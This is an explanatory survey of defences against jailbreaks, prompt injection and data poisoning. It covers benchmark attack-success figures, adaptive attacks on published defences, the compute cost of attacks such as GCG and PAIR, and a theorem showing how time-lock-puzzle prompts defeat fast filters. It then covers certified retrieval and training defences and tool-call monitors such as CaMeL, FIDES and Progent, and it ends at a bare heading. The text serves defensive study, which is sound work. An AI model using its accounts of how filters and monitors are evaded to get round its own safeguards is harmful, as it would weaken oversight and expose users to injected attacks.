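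If every attempt were independent and had the same 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-0.047)^k$, or 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so the attempts can't have been independent with equal chances. Some test cases must have been much harder to break than others, or some attempts too alike to count separately.

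A simple mixture fits all three figures if attempts succeed 7.5% of the time on 63% of the cases and never succeed on the other 37%.

| Attempts | Measured | Independent, equal chances | Mixture of weak and strong cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Other mixtures would also fit and would give different predictions for a thousand attempts. But if this one is roughly right, the averages are misleading for any particular service. A patient attacker can expect to get past an assistant like the weak cases almost every time, but one like the strong cases may withstand every attack in the collection.

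Claude models came close to perfect scores on that benchmark, and Anthropic has since replaced it with a harder one built with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI testing institutes. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to the news site TechFeed. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen, compared with 5.5% with fifteen for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model yet on this benchmark.

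In OpenAI's own tests, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the attack came directly through chat and 3.77% of the time when it was hidden in content that an agent read. These rates can't be used to rank Sol against Opus 5, because the attacks were different. Comparisons were even harder in June 2026, when VentureBeat looked at four large developers and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

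### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark consists of attacks written before the test, often before the defence existed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts how adaptive attackers defeated twelve published defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect on fixed tests.

Bayoumi and colleagues measured the gap for cheap defences that an operator can add without retraining the model. A reminder repeats the safety rules after the user's message. Marking wraps the message in delimiters and tells the model to treat it as data. Their layered defence does both, then has the model re-read its own answer in a fresh context and withdraw it if it looks harmful. They ran 300 fixed harmful prompts, then gave a second language model ten attempts at each goal. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open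 model:

| Defence | Attack success, fixed prompts | Attack success, ten attempts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Marking | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

Most of the rise seems to come from repeated attempts, because the attacker's first attempt did about as well as the fixed prompts. When Bayoumi and colleagues hid the model's replies, so that the attacker learned only that it had failed, the attacker still beat the layered defence on 41 of 100 goals. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed test also ranked the weaker of two defences above the stronger.

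The refusal rates in the last column are much higher than Anthropic's 0.05%, mainly because the harmless prompts here were written to resemble harmful ones.

### Counting the attacker's computation

Cryptographers describe the strength of a code by the work needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose doing the same for language models. They add up the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any helper model, and plot the share of successful attacks against this computation. Their main summary measure is the average computation at which half of the attacks have succeeded.

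They applied it to Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and a set of standard disguises for harmful requests, each run for up to ten steps. The figures are in trillions of operations.

| Training stage | GCG | PAIR | Stock disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After imitating example answers | never reached half | never reached half | 52 |
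| After learning from preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |

The model was hardest to attack after the first stage of fine-tuning, and later stages removed some of that protection. Safety training also had mixed effects. A safety-trained version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 took about 40% more computation to break with PAIR, but GCG's success rate against it rose from 36% to 67%.

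Measuring attack success after ten steps would have hidden some of these differences, because two models can both fail every time even when one takes ten times as much effort to break. Making models harder to break is a sensible aim, since attackers with limited resources may well choose another target.

The attacks so far have needed very little compute, however. The GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 harmful goals, or about one to three minutes per goal. The figures also cover only the attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran, and one that needs less compute may exist. Attackers can also reuse their work, since GCG endings optimised on one model worked on another 15% of the time with no new search.

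Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. A technique that took months to find but is now public gets the full score for ease of obtaining it.

### A theorem about filters

Better tests might still not show whether a good enough filter exists. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models no fast prompt filter can work.

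Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard example, the solver has to square a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $N$:

$$x \to x^2 \to x^4 \to \cdots \to x^{2^t} \pmod N.$$

Anyone who knows the two prime factors of $N$ can get the final result without doing all $t$ squarings. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do them one after another, so extra computers don't help. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist.

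Given any source of innocent prompts with enough variety in their wording, Ball and colleagues construct an attacker who produces prompts in much the same way but chooses words that encode a puzzle with a harmful instruction inside. They also construct a model that recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than this model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The filter must therefore let both kinds through or block both.

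Ball and colleagues built the model to make the filter fail, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model. It doesn't show that any model on sale behaves like this, or how often today's filters fail. Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing to the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, in which the thief exploited a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

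The assumption about speed is realistic. The small classifier in Anthropic's system takes less compute to run than the model it protects, and Ball and colleagues remark that an operator with an equally capable filter could use it in place of the model. The probe, unlike an outside filter, reads the protected model's internal numbers, so it can use computation that an outside filter would have to repeat. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires this kind of access, although their theorem does not guarantee that a probe will succeed.

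They prove a related result for filters on answers, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It matters less for a filter on weapon recipes, which an expert can identify immediately.

### Filters as one layer

An imperfect filter can still be useful. If two defences each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier caught more jailbreaks than combining the two classifiers.

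In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The company therefore combines refusal training, classifiers and monitoring. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. In June 2026, days after the release of Claude Fable 5, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. By September, the system card for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

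Such reports depend on what counts as a jailbreak. A well-known hacker published screenshots of Fable 5 discussing explosives and other sensitive subjects. The company told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

A filter that stops most malicious emails would reduce how often the hospital's assistant has to rely on its other protections. Limits on what the assistant can do with its tools would then have to contain the damage from the emails that get through. Narisetty and colleagues recommend combining filters and limits in this way, because filters and training can reduce the number of incidents but can't guarantee a maximum.

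Monitoring reduces privacy, because the provider can only search conversations it keeps. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic made 30-day retention of all traffic mandatory for these models. A hospital that used one would have to let the provider keep its prompts, including any patient data in them, for that period.

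## Certificates against poisoned documents and training data

Filters look for harmful requests and answers, so they would probably miss a false dosage table that looks like any other table in the hospital's guideline library. Certificates against poisoned data limit how much a few bad items can change the result, even if those items go undetected.

The method is to split the data into separate groups, get an answer from each group alone, and combine the answers. Suppose ten groups vote, eight for one answer and two for another. An attacker who controls two of the groups can at most move two votes, which makes it six to four, and the result stands. Each corrupted group narrows the lead by at most two votes, so the winner is safe against $k$ corrupted groups if

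$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. The proof allows the attacker to put anything at all in those groups. Unlike the random copies that certify altered prompts, the groups don't overlap, so each poisoned item affects only one vote.

### RobustRAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, applied this idea to retrieved passages. They assume an attacker who knows the whole system and can insert a limited number of passages, with any content and at any rank. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, class this defence, RobustRAG, among those that limit the influence of bad passages that may reach the model. Other defences try to filter out or demote such passages beforehand.

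RobustRAG begins by having the model read each passage separately with the question and either answer or reply "I don't know". A malicious passage can spoil its own answer, but it can't make the model ignore the other passages, because they aren't in the same prompt. An operator can also put several passages in each prompt, which gives the model more context for each answer but leaves fewer votes.

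A vote can combine multiple-choice answers directly. Free text is harder to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "six hours" and "fast for six hours". One of RobustRAG's two solutions is to count keywords. It extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those whose counts fall below a threshold. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages.

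Suppose a clinician asks how long a patient must fast before a scan, and the software retrieves ten passages. An attacker has planted one that says twelve hours, displacing the lowest-ranked of the original ten, which mentioned "six hours" and "clear fluids". With Xiang and colleagues' settings for short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers given, which here means two.

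| Keyword | Count before the attack | Count in the nine clean answers left | Possible count under attack | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six hours | 7 | 6 | 6 or 7 | always |
| solid food | 4 | 4 | 4 or 5 | always |
| clear fluids | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | attacker decides |
| twelve hours | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | never |

The attacker can lower each keyword's count by at most one, by displacing a passage, and raise it by at most one, however often the planted passage repeats the keyword. Only "clear fluids" is in doubt, so there are two possible keyword lists. To certify the question, the researchers run the model on both lists and check that both answers are right. Each additional doubtful keyword doubles the number of lists, and the researchers give up when there are more than 15.

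An attacker can still amplify a mistake already in the library. If one clean passage came from an outdated guideline that gave twelve hours, the planted passage would raise the count to two, enough to keep the keyword. The threshold also falls when few passages produce an answer. If only four clean passages did, the planted one would bring the total to five answers, a fifth of which is one, so the planted passage alone would be enough to keep "twelve hours". Xiang and colleagues' published certification procedure does not check for this case, because it covers only keywords from the clean answers.

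In RobustRAG's other method, the model reads each passage separately, and the software adds up the next-token probabilities across passages. Suppose the nine clean passages give "six" a total of 6.3 and "eight" a total of 1.4. No probability can exceed 1, so one corrupted passage can reduce the lead of 4.9 by at most 1. The software still picks "six", then repeats the process for the next token.

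In longer answers, when the lead is small, the software uses the token the model would choose without any passages. The certification must then follow both continuations wherever the attacker could decide between them. A few of the long-answer experiments produced more than a thousand possible answers, and the researchers checked a random hundred, so those figures are estimates rather than guarantees.

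In 2024 RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly on RealtimeQA, a test about recent news, and 38% of the questions had a certificate against one corrupted passage in ten. The ordinary system scored 69%, with no certificates. The test used only 100 questions, so the two-point difference in accuracy means little. For multiple-choice questions, which need no keywords, the certified share was about 70%.

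Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack. When Xiang and colleagues planted false passages, RobustRAG with keywords and the Mistral-7B model still answered 72% of questions correctly, and the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The true worst-case accuracy is between the certified 38% and the observed 72%. Certified accuracy was zero when five of the ten passages were corrupted. The defence made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

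### Selecting passages

Building an answer from a handful of keywords loses detail. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) retested RobustRAG's keyword method with GPT-4o-mini and no attack. The short biographies it produced scored 61 out of 100, compared with 81 for the undefended system.

The paper's own method also gets an answer from each passage, but uses these answers only to choose which passages to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The method then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked passages, and the main model reads that set together. The main model's biographies scored 80 without an attack and 78 or 79 with one injected passage.

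Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a malicious passage shrinks towards zero as the number of passages grows, if at most a fifth are corrupted and the contradiction checker's mistakes are rare enough and independent of each other. With ten passages, two of them corrupted, their conditions require the checker to wrongly flag fewer than about 6% of clean pairs. Its overall error rate was about 9% on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately hard one. Those tests aren't quite the same task, but they give little reason to think the theorem applies to ten passages.

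A top-ranked malicious passage is also hard to exclude. In a version that samples from fifty passages, such a passage was included in the final selection for 61% of questions, and for 72% when the attacker worded it to avoid contradictions. Shen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover passages that seem harmless when read alone but carry a different message when other passages are present, a possibility they acknowledge.

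*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the embeddings of retrieved passages instead of generating an answer for each passage. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so similar passages have similar lists. By default, the software retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It represents each set as a point and looks for the point around which more than half of all the points cluster most closely. It then averages the embeddings in that point's set, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and passes the result to the model.

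The method needs more than half of the sets to be clean. For $K$ passages, sets of size $n$ and $\varepsilon$ corrupted passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

If one of the eight passages is corrupted, 35 of the 56 sets are clean. If two are corrupted, only 20 sets are clean, so the default settings tolerate exactly one corrupted passage. Tan and colleagues say when describing their attacker that clean and poisoned sets need not be clearly separated. But in their appendix they assume a gap between the two, and concede that without one no method of this type can guarantee a clean choice.

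The certificate limits the angle by which the attacker can shift the selected embedding. It doesn't show whether the answer is correct. With Mistral-7B and planted false passages, the bound averaged 70 to 78 degrees, depending on the dataset. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity by this measure, so a bound of 78 degrees permits a very large change in meaning.

PRA-RAG's test results are better than its certificate. The paper's headline figures for MS-MARCO, a set of search questions, are 71% accuracy and 1% attack success. The comparison with other defences gives somewhat lower accuracy:

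| Defence | Accuracy, Mistral-7B | Attack success, Mistral-7B | Accuracy, Vicuna-7B | Attack success, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 18% | 35% | 33% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 66% | 12% | 40% | 7% |
| PRA-RAG | 63% | 1% | 68% | 1% |

PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question with Mistral, compared with 26 for RobustRAG. With sixteen passages, PRA-RAG took more than a minute. Sampling 200 sets instead of trying them all reduced this to about 12 seconds, but Tan and colleagues prove only that sampling won't overestimate the radius behind the certificate. An underestimate would make the certified bound too small, and they rule that out only by experiment.

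### Poisoned training data

The same kind of vote can protect a model against poisoned training examples. In 2020 Levine and Feizi proposed splitting a training set into separate parts, called shards, and training a classifier on each. One poisoned example can then corrupt only one classifier's vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended this to models that generate text.

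Generated text is harder to certify than a label because changing one token affects every later token. In one method, the models vote on each token and all continue from the winning token, so the guarantee for a sequence is only as strong as the guarantee for its least protected token.

The certificates cover two properties. Stability means that the attacker can't change any token of the output, which matters when the output is a drug dose. Validity means that the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. For example, a model giving cleaning advice may begin with "You should" or "To clean", as long as it never recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

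Suppose twenty models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request, with twelve votes for "Sorry", six for "I" and two for "Sure". The lead of six makes the word stable against two poisoned examples. To make "Sure" win, an attacker would have to move votes to it from "Sorry". Moving four votes leaves "Sorry" ahead by eight to six, moving five produces a tie, and moving six makes "Sure" win. Validity therefore holds against four poisoned examples.

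Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula gives seven as the smallest number of poisoned examples that could succeed here, but six are enough. The formula seems to count the two votes "Sure" already had as votes the attacker must still win. If the experiments used this formula, their validity figures may be too high wherever some models already favoured the harmful token.

One study certified tool calls by dividing 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and fine-tuning a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different valid call. The models picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

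Running all 500 models one at a time on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the vote up to six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of poisoned examples needed fell to 163.

Ghitu and Wicker also certified training on human preferences. They used 20 shards and three open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the three models.

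| Guarantee for the first token | One poisoned example | Nine poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker can't change it (stability, plain vote) | 86–95% of prompts | 10–46% |
| Attacker can't make it the harmful token (validity) | 100% | 26–55% |

The guarantee holds for at most nine corrupted models, because ten would be half the vote. Stability also drops quickly as the answer gets longer. With one poisoned example, a plain vote guaranteed about the first six tokens on average.

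A guarantee for a batch of 100 prompts looks much stronger, with validity at 93–99% for nine poisoned examples, because the attacker has to corrupt the same models for every prompt. But it establishes only that a certain share of the prompts are safe, not which ones.

Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover. It succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote. The vote therefore seems to help well beyond its certified range, but there is no guarantee that it would help against other attacks there.

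These certificates cover only fine-tuning. All the shard models start from the same pre-trained model, so text planted in the pre-training data could affect every vote. Extending the guarantee to pre-training would require training hundreds of models from scratch, each on a small fraction of the text, and running all of them to produce each token. Because the proof concerns only training, an instruction hidden in an email could still cause a certified tool call.

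### Questions without enough good passages

A certificate for retrieved passages depends on the number of useful passages, and ten results on a rare disease may include only two. If the attacker plants two more, the model cannot tell from the passages alone which pair is right. Xiang and colleagues consider such questions beyond the reach of any defence of this type. In the experiment described earlier, attackers planted five texts per question, enough to fill half of a ten-passage list.

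In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object that this approach also assumes that each good passage can answer the question by itself. Often, no single passage can. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that many tasks need evidence from several rounds of retrieval. For example, a clinician who asks for a safe dose may need the patient's kidney results from one document and the dosing rule from another. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer and suggest splitting harder ones into simpler parts.

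Voting is a particularly poor fit for patient records, because a blood result may appear in only one document, and voting can't protect a fact without a second source. It suits the hospital's guideline library better, where several documents may give the same advice. The keyword method would also work with a rented model, since it needs only the model's written answers.

Pathmanathan and colleagues try to avoid these problems by moving the defence into the retrieval software. They split each document into fragments, search with different combinations of fragments, and keep the documents that appear most often. This takes less computation than running the language model on every passage, but the voting guarantee no longer holds because the software selects several documents instead of one. Keeping only one would restore the guarantee but might discard much of the useful material.

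None of these papers reports a public service that uses its method. Shen and colleagues timed a prototype but warn that live commercial search may bring problems their test questions don't reveal.

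## Limits enforced outside the model on agents that use tools

Developers can limit the damage from prompt injection by putting an ordinary program between the model and its tools. The program decides which actions to carry out, and it enforces its rules even when the model follows malicious instructions in an email.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them as part of a query. Narisetty and colleagues explain that developers solved this by setting the query's structure first and inserting the user's text afterwards, so the database can treat that text only as data. This works because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets software separate commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and models are trained to follow instructions wherever they appear in the prompt. Narisetty and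 colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models keep instructions and data apart.

Security engineers call the program around the model a reference monitor. J. P. Anderson wrote in 1972 that it must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. A second language model acting as the guard would fail at least the last requirement.

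### One email task, three designs

Suppose a clinician asks the hospital's assistant to summarise her three latest emails and message the summary to a colleague, Dr Osei. One email is from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction to send a patient's blood results to an outside address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits the work between two models, an idea that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model sees only the clinician's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Here the program would have three steps:

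1. Fetch the three latest emails.
2. Ask the second model to summarise them.
3. Send the summary to Dr Osei.

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The second model reads the emails but has no tools, and the interpreter stores that model's answer in a variable. The hidden instruction may spoil the summary, but it can't add a fourth step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that this requires the second model to have no control over which steps run.

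A fixed plan isn't enough if the attacker can change the values it uses. If the clinician had asked the assistant to send a document to an address given in an email, the attacker could have supplied the address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels before each tool call, so it can refuse to send a confidential document to an unauthorised address, including one that the second model extracted from a malicious email.

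*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planning model work one step at a time. Each piece of data has a trust label and a secrecy label, and the software combines the labels whenever it combines the data. This tracking is called information-flow control. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is labelled untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

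With a simpler planner, reading the emails would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the software would then block anything the planner tried to send. FIDES instead stores the emails and shows the planner only a placeholder name. The planner has an isolated model summarise the stored emails, receives a second placeholder for the summary, and requests a message to Dr Osei containing that placeholder. Since the planner chose the tool and the recipient without seeing any untrusted text, the software allows the call, even though the message is untrusted.

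Sometimes the planner needs information from the emails, such as whether one of them asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no. A rule may then let the planner see the answer, because a single bit can hardly contain an instruction, although an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks only its tool calls. A language model turns the clinician's request into a list of rules, for example that the agent may read three emails and send messages to Dr Osei. The agent then reads the emails itself and may well follow the attacker's instructions. But a message to an outside address matches none of the rules, so Progent blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the original task.

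The rules may have to change partway through a task. If the clinician says "do what Alice's email asks", nobody can know which tools the task needs until the agent has read Alice's email. The rule-writing model then proposes a new policy $P'$ to replace the old one, $P$. A logic solver compares the sets of tool calls they allow, $A(P')$ and $A(P)$. If

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

the change only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's permissions can't grow without that approval, even if an email has fooled the model that writes the rules.

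### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated workplace with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attack text appears where untrusted content naturally would, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks whether the attack succeeded, for instance by testing whether money has moved.

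CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES using GPT-4o, with and without its checks on tool calls. They compared it with a basic planner that puts everything it reads directly into the conversation. The attack counts exclude cases they judged AgentDojo had misclassified. The other columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

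| Planner | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The checks stopped every attack, whichever planner the agent used. Placeholders let FIDES complete more tasks than the basic planner did under the same checks, but on average it still completed only about 50%, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's poor handling of placeholders. With o1, a model that reasons before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

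The zeros depend on accurate labels, and the labels here were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A hospital would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o and kept the agent about as useful as before. But in that test, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. The theorem about permissions therefore contributed little, and the 1.0% is an empirical result rather than a guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few of them to check.

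### Noninterference and the LLMbda calculus

A test on AgentDojo can't show that no leak exists, so some researchers have tried to prove that none does. The classic standard is noninterference, which a program satisfies if changing the secrets never changes anything an outside observer can see. The definition also works for trust, where changing the untrusted inputs must never change a result the program labels trusted.

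FIDES meets only a weaker standard, explicit secrecy, which covers the direct copying of data but not what someone could infer from the agent's choices, such as the order in which it calls tools. Costa and colleagues, who prove this property, considered noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for every program in the LLMbda calculus, a small language for writing agents. Each value and each conversation with the model has a label. If a program puts an untrusted email into a conversation, all of the model's later output in that conversation is untrusted, including any code. To keep the email out of the main conversation, the program can query the model in a temporary copy and then discard the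 copy.

A model's answers are random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in things that the observer may not see. Let $\mu_0(q)$ and $\mu_1(q)$ be the chances that each run finishes with the visible result $q$. If both runs always finish, the theorem makes these chances equal. But the interpreter sometimes halts a program to prevent a leak, and whether it halts can itself depend on the secret. For the general case, the theorem guarantees that some $\omega$ exists with

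$$\mu_0(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \mu_1(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1.$$

Now let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the chances that the runs never finish. It follows that

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q \left|\mu_0(q)-\mu_1(q)\right| \;\le\; \frac{h_0+h_1}{2}.$$

If each run has a 2% chance of failing to finish, the secret can change the probability of any visible outcome by at most two percentage points.

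Garby and colleagues find $\omega$ by altering the program so that it skips a computation as soon as it depends on hidden data and returns a blank value instead. This version gives the same results whatever the hidden data are, and it finishes at least as often as the original, so its probabilities can serve as $\omega$ for both runs. They checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof system, and the agent runs on the same interpreter that they proved correct.

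CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and then changes it to "no" unless a bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL's interpreter raises a label only when an assignment runs, so when the program skips the change, the flag keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is above the threshold. The loop that retries failed programs is outside the interpreter and creates a second leak. Each failure can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can cause enough retries could recover all of it.

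An agent sometimes has to treat untrusted data as trusted. For example, it might sort an email into one of eight categories and use the category as the subject of a reply. The LLMbda calculus requires an explicit command for this, called endorsement, that a reviewer can find in the code. In this example, the attacker can influence at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A second theorem guarantees that endorsement can't expose secrets, but endorsement does weaken the protection against untrusted influence.

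Garby and colleagues also built an agent in the language and ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of them when there was no attack. CaMeL completed 67% with its label checks off and 38% with them on. The margins of error are around 20 points or more, so the difference between 75% and 67% may be due to chance. But CaMeL's checks seem to reduce completion on these tasks much more than one would expect from its overall score of 77%. Across three models, attacks on the new agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The theorems don't rule out such failures, because the planning model may write endorsements into its code.

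### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference can forbid what a user wants an agent to do. If the clinician tells the assistant to send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, the assistant violates noninterference by complying. One remedy is to specify what the agent may release for each task, but that takes work and has to be redone whenever the task changes.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids the list by comparing the agent with an imaginary one. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of secrets that an attacker can tell apart from what the agent sends. The real agent is relatively secure if

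$$\text{leaks of the real agent} \subseteq \text{leaks of the reference agent}.$$

If an attacker's email says "send your calendar" and the assistant complies, this is not a violation, because the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. If the email also gets the assistant to include a password reset code, the assistant fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent send that code.

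One defence that Dongol analyses is a fence, which takes tools away from the agent for the rest of the session. Suppose an agent that can send messages reads an untrusted email and then a secret. With a late fence, raised after the agent has read both, the email can make the agent send the secret before the fence is raised. If the agent raises the fence between the two, it can't send that secret, but it may already have sent something it remembered from an earlier session. Only an early fence, raised before the agent reads the email, prevents both leaks.

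Dongol's fence theorem covers a monitor that withdraws the tools automatically at the first untrusted read. Every plan is then relatively secure, under these assumptions:

- A trusted program fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and every tool call and every read goes through the monitor.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call, and only to a tool that the fence removes.
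- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't decide whether to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get through, but not their timing and not the refusals.
- Nothing gives the tools back while the untrusted text is still in the conversation.

The basic theorem applies to tasks that end. For an agent that runs in an endless loop, Dongol also has to assume that the model can't go on obeying injected instructions forever. The theorem's definition of what the attacker observes means that it compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages, so it might not rule out a leak through the number of messages.

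Relative security can also count an injection as secure when it leaks much more than the plan does. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a patient's code and replies only "right" or "wrong". An injection that sends out the whole code would still count as secure, because for any two codes the plan already allows a guess that tells them apart. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case, and the fence theorem holds for that version too.

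A fence would be secure but useless for the clinician's task, because it would remove the messaging tool when the assistant read the emails, and the summary would never reach Dr Osei. The reference agent would lose the tool as well, so the fence would still meet the criterion, as would a monitor that blocked everything.

The clinician could approve the message instead. If she approves only the use of the messaging tool, an injected call may run first and use up her approval. If she approves the exact text and recipient, the monitor lets nothing else through. Dongol proves the second approach is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, provided the model doesn't obey injections forever. An attacker who can also time the messages may still learn something.

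Dongol worked through 25 such examples and checked the proofs in another computer proof system, Isabelle/HOL. The agents in these examples are deliberately tiny, and a verdict of "secure" often covers only the one attack in the example.

### An independent test of Progent

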